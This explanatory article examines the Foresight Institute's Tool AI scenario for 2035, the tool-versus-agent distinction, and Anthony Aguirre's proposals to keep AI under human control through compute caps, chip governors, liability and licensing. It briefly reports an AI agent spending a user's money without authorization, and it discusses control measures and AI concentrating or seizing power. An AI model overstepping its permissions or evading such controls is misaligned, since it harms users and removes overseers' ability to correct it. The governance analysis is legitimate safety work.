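# The Tool AI scenario of the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project

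## The AI Pathways project and its definition of Tool AI

AI Pathways is a pair of scenarios about how the world might look in 2035 if people steered artificial intelligence away from its present course. The Foresight Institute, a research organization, published both in August 2025. The Tool AI scenario describes a society that builds very capable AI tools but holds back from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. In the companion scenario, d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration of technology), progress comes from bottom-up coordination, privacy-protecting infrastructure and resilient systems.

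The project belongs to Existential Hope, a Foresight program that Beatrice Erkers directs. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* starts from the premise that the risks and timelines of AI get plenty of attention "for good reasons", while few people describe futures that are both desirable and realistic. The institute added in its launch announcement that most talk of the future follows a few trajectories, usually involving AGI, short timelines or centralized control. It picked Tool AI and d/acc because people in the field often mention them but rarely work them out in practical detail.

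Linda Petrini and Erkers wrote both reports. They interviewed experts and then took the drafts through several rounds of feedback. Thirteen people contributed interviews, feedback or both to the Tool AI report. Three worked at companies that develop AI: Saffron Huang at Anthropic, Joel Leibo at DeepMind and Rif A. Saurous at Google. Anton Korinek, Konrad Kording and Bradley Love came from universities and a national laboratory. The others were Adam Marblestone, Ben Reinhardt, Cecilia Tilli, Jeremy Barton, Kristian Rönn, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Anthony Aguirre, most of them from small research organizations and nonprofits.

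Petrini and Erkers offer the scenario as a future that is plausible under certain conditions. The Foresight Institute's announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong called the two reports starting points for criticism and stress-testing, "not predictions or endorsements". The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts questions tied to the reports' milestones. The text is Petrini and Erkers' synthesis of what they heard from the thirteen contributors, none of whom is bound by it.

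According to the report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This is weaker support than it sounds because the authors chose whom to interview. One reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement contrasted the finding with a poll they had run on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which a ban on AI agents received one of 39 votes. The reader conceded that the poll option implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the interviewees had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would keep the option of AGI open until society is better prepared for it, and that they might have reacted very differently to a future "locked in forever".

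### Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre has a larger role in this history than the other twelve. The project lists Aguirre's affiliations as Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and which Aguirre leads as chief executive. Five months before AI Pathways appeared, Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay urging governments to prevent AGI and favor what it also calls Tool AI. Aguirre wrote the essay in a personal capacity but described it as compatible with the Institute's positions. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 episode of the Institute's podcast, Aguirre again argued for purpose-built tools under human control.

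The Future of Life Institute has also funded Existential Hope, the program behind the scenarios. Its *2025 Grants* lists a grant to expand the program, and the grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2026), gives the amount as $485,000. Two earlier notices record $1,000,000 for the Foresight Institute in July 2023 and $290,000 for Existential Hope and a second program in October 2023. None of the three notices mentions AI Pathways, so they don't show whether any of this money was meant for the scenarios. But the Future of Life Institute counts the scenarios among the sub-projects of its own *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, and it discussed them with Erkers on its podcast in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025).

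Agreement between the scenario and Aguirre's essay therefore does not show two independent groups reaching the same view, though this does not make the scenario wrong.

### What the project means by a tool

The AI Pathways project defines Tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, "often narrow in scope", that speed up progress and leave judgment to people. It also describes people building such systems "without pursuing too much general or agentic intelligence". The project uses "agent" to mean a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

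The project sets no threshold for "often" or "too much", so both are open to interpretation. Its wording also combines narrowness, which is how limited a system's range of tasks is, with agency, which is how far it acts by itself. These properties can vary independently. A program that trades shares all day without asking anyone is narrow but acts on its own, while a chatbot that only answers questions, on any subject, is general but does not act on its own. The Foresight Institute presents the scenario both as a test of whether narrow AI could deliver the benefits people hope for from AGI and as a choice to "scale tools, not agents". A society could adopt either proposal without the other.

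The idea of Tool AI predates the project. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced it in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. As Karnofsky understood the charity's position, an AGI would pursue some built-in measure of success with overwhelming power, so safety depended on giving it a measure that matched human wishes. Karnofsky thought this overlooked a safer kind of design, and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can change the settings, print the route or ignore it. The program isn't rewarded for getting users to follow the route, so it has no incentive to deceive them.

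Karnofsky then described the contrast as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a data set D, the action A that would maximize a parameter P. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including what A is, its likely results and which other actions score well, while an agent executes A. Programmers can choose between these second steps wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. For example, IBM's Watson could speak its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or it could list its top candidates with a score for each.

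Critics had already told Karnofsky that scoring options well requires gathering data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given and, if more would help, reports what to collect and why. But he also allowed that people might later let the tool skip review of some steps, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. So even in the original proposal, a tool could gradually gain a little autonomy. According to LessWrong's entry on the term, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity Karnofsky had criticized, replied that tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe.

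Karnofsky's 2012 post described a way to run an AGI. His "tool-AGI" could be as intelligent as anyone liked, but it would only display its conclusions. In AI Pathways, a tool is something to build instead of AGI. The 2025 scenario is therefore more restrictive than the 2012 proposal, because it limits how general a system is as well as what it may do unasked.

### Aguirre's three-part test

Aguirre explains more exactly where such limits would fall. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. So far only humans combine all three at a high level, and he sees that combination as the source of both the greatest value and the greatest danger. He classifies a system by how many of the three properties it has strongly.

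| Property | A system has it strongly if it | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or can easily be made to | self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | covers a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
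| Intelligence | matches human experts at what it does best; a general system must do so across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scores one out of three. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, also scores one, but for a different property. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, scores two. OpenAI's o3, which is as general as GPT-4 and much better at reasoning, also scores two.

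In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives three examples of systems with one strong property, which pose the fewest problems. An auction bidding bot acts on its own, but it does only one task, which doesn't take much intelligence. A small language model can discuss almost anything, but not very competently, and it doesn't act. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, but it plays only that game and is easy to control. Systems with two strong properties are more useful and riskier, but Aguirre would still permit them under closer management. Each of the examples in *How to not build AGI* lacks one property: a limited personal assistant lacks expert intelligence, a self-driving car lacks generality, and a capable general system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. Only systems that combine all three properties fall outside Tool AI.

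The other half of the definition is control, which Aguirre breaks into two requirements. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must keep the key decisions. To the extent that the system acts by itself, there must also be a guarantee limiting what it can do, with a stated probability of failure and a justification for that figure, as in other safety-critical fields. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply such guarantees, but concedes that it now works only for quite short programs and simple properties. A system that meets both requirements may still be dangerous, but Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

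This version of Tool AI is looser than the project's because it allows general systems, up to roughly human level, and some agents. The essay's examples of Tool AI include "competent but narrow and controllable agents" alongside advanced coding assistants.

### Coding agents and chatbots with tools

A current coding agent is much harder to classify than AlphaGo. Given a written request, it reads existing code, edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes, often over hundreds of steps without a person approving each one. That counts as strong autonomy under Aguirre's wording. It also shows strong intelligence, matching a skilled professional on many programming tasks. Its generality depends on whether one considers the product, which has the limited job of writing software, or the model inside it, which can also draft a contract or explain a medical paper.

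In a proposal on legal liability, Aguirre defined a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited scope that its makers specifically designed and trained it for. A general model in a programmer's harness does not fit that definition, which suggests that the coding agent is strong in all three properties, or very close to it. The coding assistants that Aguirre listed as Tool AI in early 2025 mostly suggested code to a person who decided what to keep. Products sold under much the same name have since gone beyond what the essay counted as Tool AI.

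A chatbot can cross the line between tool and agent without any change to the model. Suppose a company takes a chatbot that only answers questions and gives it a web browser, a file system and the ability to run programs. The company also adds a short piece of software that feeds each result back in as the next prompt, and someone then assigns the system a week's research. In Karnofsky's terms, the company has replaced "display" with "execute". If a person must approve each action, the system is still arguably a tool. Many such products let the user switch off the approvals, so whether the system is a tool or an agent can depend on a setting.

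Whether the switch matters depends on how reliable the model is, because errors compound over many steps. Aguirre points out that a model must be about 97 percent reliable at each step to complete a 20-step task even half the time. By the same arithmetic, a model that is 90 percent reliable at each step completes one such task in eight, and a model that is 99.5 percent reliable completes nine in ten. The same added software can therefore make a reliable model autonomous while doing little for an unreliable one. This helps explain why GPT-4 could serve as an example of a non-autonomous model even though programmers were running it in such loops in 2023.

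Aguirre anticipates the problem by defining a system as autonomous if people can "easily" make it so. Read literally, however, this includes nearly every strong general chatbot, even the "smart and general passive 'oracles'" that Aguirre wants to keep. He grants in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that no one can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models with a deliberately weakened ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the system less useful for planning.

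## The world of 2035 in the scenario and what it assumes

Petrini and Erkers's scenario for 2035 depends on an earlier choice by society, in which developers put their money and effort into better tools instead of agents. Powerful AI still arrives, but people continue to make the decisions.

In science, a program might rank ten thousand candidate molecules overnight, and chemists would then decide which twenty to make. A doctor might see a model's diagnosis and the reasons for it, then choose the treatment. Officials could use a model to compare the likely effects of several tax plans, but elected representatives would pick one. In the notes to its interview with Erkers, the Future of Life Institute describes Tool AI as a path that prioritizes human oversight and democratic control.

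The interview also covered a tension between safety and speed, which is hard to escape. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people spend ten of them on judgments that they refuse to hand over. A perfect tool could eliminate the other 90 hours, making the project ten times faster, but any further speedup would require people to review less. A Tool AI society would be tempted to cut review in every field where a rival might do so first.

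The temptation to skip human review is weaker when the delay comes from the physical world. If a medical trial has to follow patients for two years, an AI system that skips review saves a few days at most.

Metaculus is keeping its questions about the project open until 2030, halfway through the period the scenario covers, so forecasters can judge how accurate the scenario has been so far without waiting until 2035.

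### Capital dividend funds

Petrini and Erkers propose sharing the gains through "capital dividend funds". In a passage that a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute's launch post, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. In the passage, this is called universal basic capital, which means that each citizen gets income from a share in productive assets and does not have to live on wages alone.

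The list of assets shows that a Tool AI society could be highly automated. A robot fleet that earns enough to pay dividends to a whole population must do much of its work without a person guiding each movement. Aguirre counts robots as strongly autonomous but would permit them if they are narrow. So people in 2035 could still control the important decisions but have lost many of today's jobs.

Berggruen and Gardels argue for the idea in *Universal Basic Capital*. In the industrial era, people earned wages because machines needed workers to run them. If AI weakens that link, wages will no longer spread prosperity as well as they did, so Berggruen and Gardels want everyone to own part of the technology instead.

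A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, could also spread the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares this with a state fund. Under a basic income, citizens influence the capital only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate the firms that do business in their territory. A state fund gives citizens somewhat more control because the state is also a shareholder, with a say in the firms and a claim on their dividends wherever they operate. This matters for countries without large AI companies of their own, which could buy shares abroad, though the poorest would struggle to afford them.

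The passage does not explain how the funds would acquire these assets. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, notes that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and that Canada's public pension fund invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking shares directly through the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would pay out to the public as it grew. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge the law's constitutionality if it passes.

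The bill would also give the government votes and seats on company boards. As a shareholder, the government could use them to keep a company building tools. But it would also profit when the company sold more capable and more autonomous systems, and citizens who relied on the dividend might punish a government that gave up those profits.

The size of the dividend is a harder problem than ownership. The bill's text, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office released, cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. Alaska created that fund from oil revenue fifty years ago and paid residents a dividend of $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,312 each in 2023. A payment that can fall by 60 percent in a year can supplement a salary but not reliably replace it. Replacing salaries would also take far more capital. If a fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year, a yearly dividend of $12,000 requires $300,000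 of assets per citizen, or about $100 trillion for a country with the population of the United States.

AI would therefore have to make the economy much richer before dividends could support people. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) derived a formula for how productive AI must become, relative to earlier automation, before its profits could fund a basic income without additional taxes or new jobs. The formula treats the economy as a long series of tasks that machines can take over, and assumes that one task is a poor substitute for another (in economists' terms, an elasticity of substitution below 1). Under this assumption, AI's profits can grow much more slowly than its abilities. If AI makes designing houses almost free, for example, people still need builders, who then receive most of the money spent on houses, while the owners of the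 design software earn little from improving it further.

Nayebi's threshold is about productivity, regardless of whether the AI is a tool or an agent. Tools could reach it in principle, but each hour of human review they require makes that harder.

In Petrini and Erkers's scenario, poverty is still a problem in 2035. The reader who quoted the passage welcomed the funds because people who lose their wages could keep some income and influence as owners. But the reader disagreed about poverty, arguing that employers will want more people for physical jobs once AI automates knowledge work, and that most poor people could earn their way out of poverty until robots take over those jobs too.

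The argument has some merit, because a richer society would want more houses built and more old people cared for. But office workers who lose their jobs would compete for the same physical work, which would hold wages down. Higher wages also wouldn't directly help people who are too old, ill or young to work. The reader's own exception matters most, because the funds in the scenario own robot fleets. Robots are therefore already doing some of that physical work by 2035, so any boom in manual wages might be short.

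### Four assumptions behind the scenario

The scenario needs at least four things to be true. The Foresight Institute states some of them openly, while others are only implied.

1. Society can get most of the benefits of AGI without building it. The Foresight Institute states a weaker version, that tools could deliver "many" of the benefits people hope for, and offers it as a possibility to explore. The stronger version is implied, because giving up AGI is attractive only if little is lost.
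2. People can keep powerful tools under control. This is stated, but as part of the definition: the project's tools are "controllable" by description. If control failed, the result would no longer count as a Tool AI world, so the scenario cannot test this assumption.
3. Companies and governments can coordinate their restraint. This is implied in the project's question about what happens "if we choose" tools, which treats thousands of competing organizations as one chooser. Aguirre is more explicit in *Keep the Future Human* and expects the effort to be "a central occupation of humanity".
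4. Society can share the gains. The dividend funds state this in part. It is also implied that governments will be able to acquire the equity and that the equity will pay enough.

The assumption about benefits supports the one about restraint, because a company or country would have a strong reason to cheat if sticking to tools meant giving up a cure for cancer or a decade of economic growth. Aguirre is more confident about the benefits than the Foresight Institute, and writes that we can get all of them without the risks so long as AI remains a human tool. Results from 2026 provide some evidence for and against this.

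### Breast cancer screening

Some of the best evidence for AI tools comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system first rated the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

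Radiologists using the AI system found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists working without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, so it does not show how many lives the system would save.

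This is very close to what Petrini and Erkers have in mind. The system does one job and a doctor makes the decision, yet patients benefit. The trial also shows how a tool can reduce human oversight. Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer. The workload fell because a second radiologist no longer looks at most of the images, so the software's output now determines how much human attention each woman's images receive.

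Narrow systems do best when the question is clear and there are many past examples with known answers. Breast screening and AlphaFold's work on proteins meet both conditions. But much of what people hope for from AGI, such as explaining why a disease develops or inventing a new kind of battery, requires working out which question to ask and combining knowledge from several fields.

### The mathematics of 2026

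General models have made their most striking progress on such open-ended work in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. Specialized mathematical software had existed for decades but had not settled the question.

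It was not an isolated success. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. A society that had limited itself to narrow systems would probably have missed most of these results.

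People directed the work to varying degrees. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. No person could have approved each step, and none needed to because the computer checked them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

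People seem to have done less in the search for a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts afterwards studied and understood the argument.

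These results count against the scenario under the Foresight Institute's definition, which stresses narrow systems. They count less against Aguirre's version, which allows general models as long as they are not also highly autonomous. A model that works for days without approval is autonomous in Aguirre's sense, but a proof has no effect on the world until people use it. A laboratory could run such a model on a computer with no outside connections, let it search without a time limit, and accept only proofs that Lean had checked. The laboratory would get nearly all of the mathematical benefit, and people would still decide what to do with the result. However, the same model could also act outside the laboratory once it was connected to other software.

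Few other fields have anything like Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the molecular machinery that biologists use to edit genes (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). A month later, nobody knew what the system did, and finding out takes laboratory work that no proof checker can replace. Agents that need no supervision therefore save less time overall in biology than in mathematics, and a society that used only tools would give up less by doing without them there.

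The extent of the agents' independence is in dispute. According to CNN, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the discovery is weaker evidence that science needs autonomous agents.

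## Rules that would keep advanced AI as tools

Tools may deliver much of what people want from AI, but companies would still have commercial reasons to sell agents, so a Tool AI society needs a way to stop them. In the Foresight Institute's scenario, human oversight is built into the design, so AI systems only make recommendations and people make the decisions.

The scenario's institutions are mostly familiar, apart from the dividend funds. The Foresight Institute's introduction to the scenarios appeals to policymakers, researchers, funders and citizens, and presents the turn to tools as a deliberate choice. It names no regulator, legal threshold or penalty. The choice would need enforcement, because if a limit existed only in one product's design, a competitor could sell a product without it. The project's team raised this problem with Aguirre in a podcast and asked him to stress-test the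 scenario's incentives, treatment of liability and plausibility.

Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* is separate from the scenario and much more specific. He expects governments to act once people widely believe that AGI would take power away from humanity. Spreading that belief could require an intense campaign by advocacy groups or, he writes, "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster".

### Caps on computation

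Aguirre starts with computation because it is the easiest part of AI to measure. Developers train large models on thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. ASML builds the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures most of them, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. Rules that bind these companies would affect nearly everyone who wants to train a very large model.

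*Keep the Future Human* sets its limits in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Developers would have to report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. No model could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre roughly equates the reporting speed with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would put the maximum speed at about 100,000 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in about four months.

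A company might try to get around the cap by training a huge model and then using its output to train a small one, a technique called distillation. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre prevents this by also counting the larger model's training toward the cap.

The chips would help enforce the rules. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key and need regular permission from a "governor" to keep working, so the governor could stop a model by withholding permission. The governor could also check where a chip is by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby.

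Better software would gradually undermine the caps. Aguirre cites an estimate that image-recognition programs needed 2.5 times less computation each year to reach the same performance. If general models improved at that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would take about 10²³ in 2035, a hundredth of the amount that triggers a report. Aguirre accepts that regulators may have to lower the cap, but a lower cap would apply to smaller, more common clusters, which weakens his argument that the plan would burden only a few large companies.

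### Liability and licensing

Computation is also a poor guide to how a system behaves, so Aguirre treats the caps as a backstop and leaves finer distinctions to liability law and licensing.

Agents have already caused the kind of harm that liability law deals with. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without authorization, according to ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). Herbosch points out in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that developers and the companies that deploy AI cannot fully anticipate what it will do. This makes negligence hard to prove, because it usually depends on what the company should have foreseen.

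For systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre would impose strict liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full damages from any liable company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to halt dangerous work.

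Developers could avoid strict liability through "safe harbors", which would return them to the ordinary liability rules. To qualify, they would have to show that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. For all but the computation test, an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

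Aguirre wants the liability law first because regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Licensing would follow, with greater duties at higher tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three properties | no duties | no duties |
| RT-1 | strong in one | no duties | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
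| RT-2 | strong in two | registration | approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus a permanent off-switch and other controls |
| RT-4 | above either computation cap | prohibited | prohibited |

AlphaFold would be in RT-1 and o3 in RT-2. Some dangerous uses would attract more scrutiny than the table implies. For example, Aguirre would probably move an expert virology system up a tier even if it were narrow and passive. Under RT-3, a developer could still build AGI below the caps by meeting the conditions, though Aguirre doubts that anyone can do so yet.

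### A medical company's choice

Suppose a company owns a general medical model and can sell it as either a diagnostic assistant or an autonomous agent. The assistant suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor decides what to do. The agent questions the patient, orders tests and prescribes drugs by itself. The figures below are illustrative and are based on a million patients a year, damages of $500,000 for each serious injury, and patients being able to prove fault in one case out of ten.

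| | Diagnostic assistant | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after running costs | $20 million | $45 million |
| Serious injuries per year | 60 | 100 |
| Total damage to patients | $30 million | $50 million |
| Profit if both face fault-based liability | $17 million | $40 million |
| Profit if only the agent faces strict liability | $17 million | loss of $5 million |

The company would sell the agent under fault-based liability but switch to the assistant under Aguirre's rules, since the assistant is passive and keeps its safe harbor. The company could also make the agent safer, and would earn more from it than from the assistant if injuries fell below 56 a year.

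At 58 injuries, the agent would be slightly safer than the assistant, but the company would still choose the assistant because it would pay for every injury the agent caused and only a tenth of those the assistant caused. Aguirre's rules therefore discourage autonomy as well as harm. He intends this, but in medicine it could harm some patients.

Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it has very little ability to act by itself "even under modest modification". The company would therefore lose the assistant's safe harbor if a hospital could turn the assistant into the agent by changing a setting.

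Liability works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance each year of receiving a faulty update that causes $2 billion of harm. The expected cost to patients is $20 million a year. But a company worth $300 million can lose at most its $300 million, so its own expected loss is only $3 million a year. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, so he also wants licensing.

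### International agreement

If only one country capped computation, developers could train their models elsewhere. Aguirre's *Appendixes* therefore propose starting with a pause in the United States that would also cover foreign companies using American chips. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that did not join the treaty. If other countries refused to cooperate, the United States could lift its pause.

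In Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre compared such a deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal is harder than the comparison suggests, because that treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas the United States and China would have to forgo superintelligence themselves. Aguirre argues that neither could control superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason not to build it. That would deter them only if both governments believed it, and he acknowledged in 2025 that they did not.

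### What *A Better Path for AI* adds

In May 2026 Aguirre returned to the subject in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. According to the announcement, reposted on the blog Donline (2026), the series proposes limits on computation and oversight that becomes stricter with capability and risk, both of which continue the 2025 plan. The announcement also describes an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that would give companies a market incentive to choose controllable tools over agents. Judging by its name, this framework puts more weight on autonomy itself than the 2025 liability rules, which depend on a combination of three properties.

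The series also covers more kinds of harm. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode list races for attention, attachment and automation alongside the race for superintelligence. An AI companion that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night may be neither autonomous nor expert, so strict liability under the 2025 plan would probably not apply to it. The episode also discusses external guardrails and limits on access, which place some of the control outside the model.

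### Temporary or permanent restraint

Neither the scenario's supporters nor Aguirre asks for a permanent ban on AGI. This largely explains why the experts interviewed could favor Tool AI while the forum poll found almost no support for banning agents, since someone can support a ten-year delay but oppose a permanent ban. The project member who replied under the Foresight Institute's announcement justified a delay by saying that society is "quite poorly prepared" for AGI now and could build it later, after adapting to Tool AI and setting up better ways to handle the risks.

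Aguirre's rules allow for the same change of course. The international agency could raise the cap if, for example, developers learned to prove their systems safe. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that waiting would do much less harm than rushing, because "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits of a safe AGI that arrived late, while a mistake could be fatal. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer. Some people who are ill now would die in the meantime, so "almost everyone" becomes less accurate as the delay grows.

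It is less clear who would decide to end the restraint. Aguirre wants deep scientific understanding and an inclusive global discussion first, but nobody can measure these the way they measure FLOP. A company eager to build AGI could say the world had met both conditions, and its opponents could deny it indefinitely. The restraint could also end without a decision, because better algorithms would make the cap ineffective unless the agency kept lowering it.

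### Concentration of power

Whoever can switch off large AI clusters has a great deal of power. A government could use it to shut down a political opponent's computers and leave its own running. By default, the company that sells the chips would control them. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his plan looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation". He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a more centralized plan from another group, in which a single international body would control all development of the most advanced AI.

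Aguirre replies that powerful AI would concentrate power even more if nobody restrained it. *All Watched Over* (2026) supports this premise, warning that concentration of power in a few organizations or in the AI itself could be the "default path". Developers make AI more intelligent by using more data, computing and electricity, so the few organizations that can afford the largest systems might capture all the economic value. Aguirre adds that government control of chips is safer than a merger between governments and AI companies that gives the state the most powerful software.

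He also suggests dividing control over the chips. For example, a chip could require permission from five out of seven governors, who would see how much computation a customer used but not the customer's data or models. To spread the benefits, he proposes publicly owned AI, payments to people who supply training data, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. But he would restrict the open release of powerful models because users can remove the safety measures, even though open release is a common proposal for decentralizing AI.

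Aguirre's reply is convincing about superintelligence, whose owner would have more power than any chip regulator. It is weaker for the years when the caps hold and the regulators are among the most powerful institutions in the world. Requiring several signatures helps only if the signatories are independent. If they are a few governments that want to keep their lead, smaller countries gain little protection.

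### Comparison with European and American law

The EU's AI Act resembles the scenario in requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Htin, an AI governance lawyer, says the reasoning behind such rules is that if a machine errs, a person should be there to intervene, correct it and bear the responsibility. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027–2028, according to AIhub. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

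The duties in the EU AI Act depend mainly on what people use a system for. A simple program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while an agent that writes software for days without supervision may not. Aguirre also objects that the Act exempts military AI and does not prohibit AGI or superintelligence.

In the *Appendixes*, Aguirre cites a 2023 American executive order as a precedent. The order, since rescinded, required developers to register models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre proposes a registration threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

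The AI industry would resist stricter rules. Aguirre observes in *Keep the Future Human* that AI companies often say they favor reasonable regulation but nearly always seem to oppose any particular proposal. Most of them publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a California bill that he considers quite light.

Neither the AI Act nor the 2023 American order set a general limit on how much a system may do alone. The AI Act can require a person to oversee an autonomous system in a high-risk use. The order's threshold was based on computation, and a customer could have turned a registered model into an agent afterwards.

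A direct limit on autonomy would need a way to measure it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. With such certificates, a regulator could let a hospital use a very capable model provided a doctor approves each prescription.

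## Whether Tool AI could compete with autonomous agents

Critics of Tool AI expect competition throughout the economy to push organizations to let agents act without human approval. A hospital that makes a doctor approve every prescription, for example, will treat patients more slowly than one that lets an agent prescribe. If patients and insurers prefer the faster hospital, the slower one has to drop the approvals or lose business. Some critics add that agents would become more intelligent than tools.

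### How tools become agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes both arguments. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build and buy the systems.

The economic argument starts with speed, because human review limits how much time better software can save, as in the example of the 100-hour research project. A rival can escape this limit by removing the person. The incentive to do so grows as the software improves. If the program's running time falls from an hour to a second, a one-minute review goes from a small fraction of the total time to nearly all of it.

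People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including slips of the mouse. Other fields may take much longer to reach that point, because a doctor can notice things about a patient that are not in the records. The Swedish breast screening trial didn't test the software alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists still improve on the software's results.

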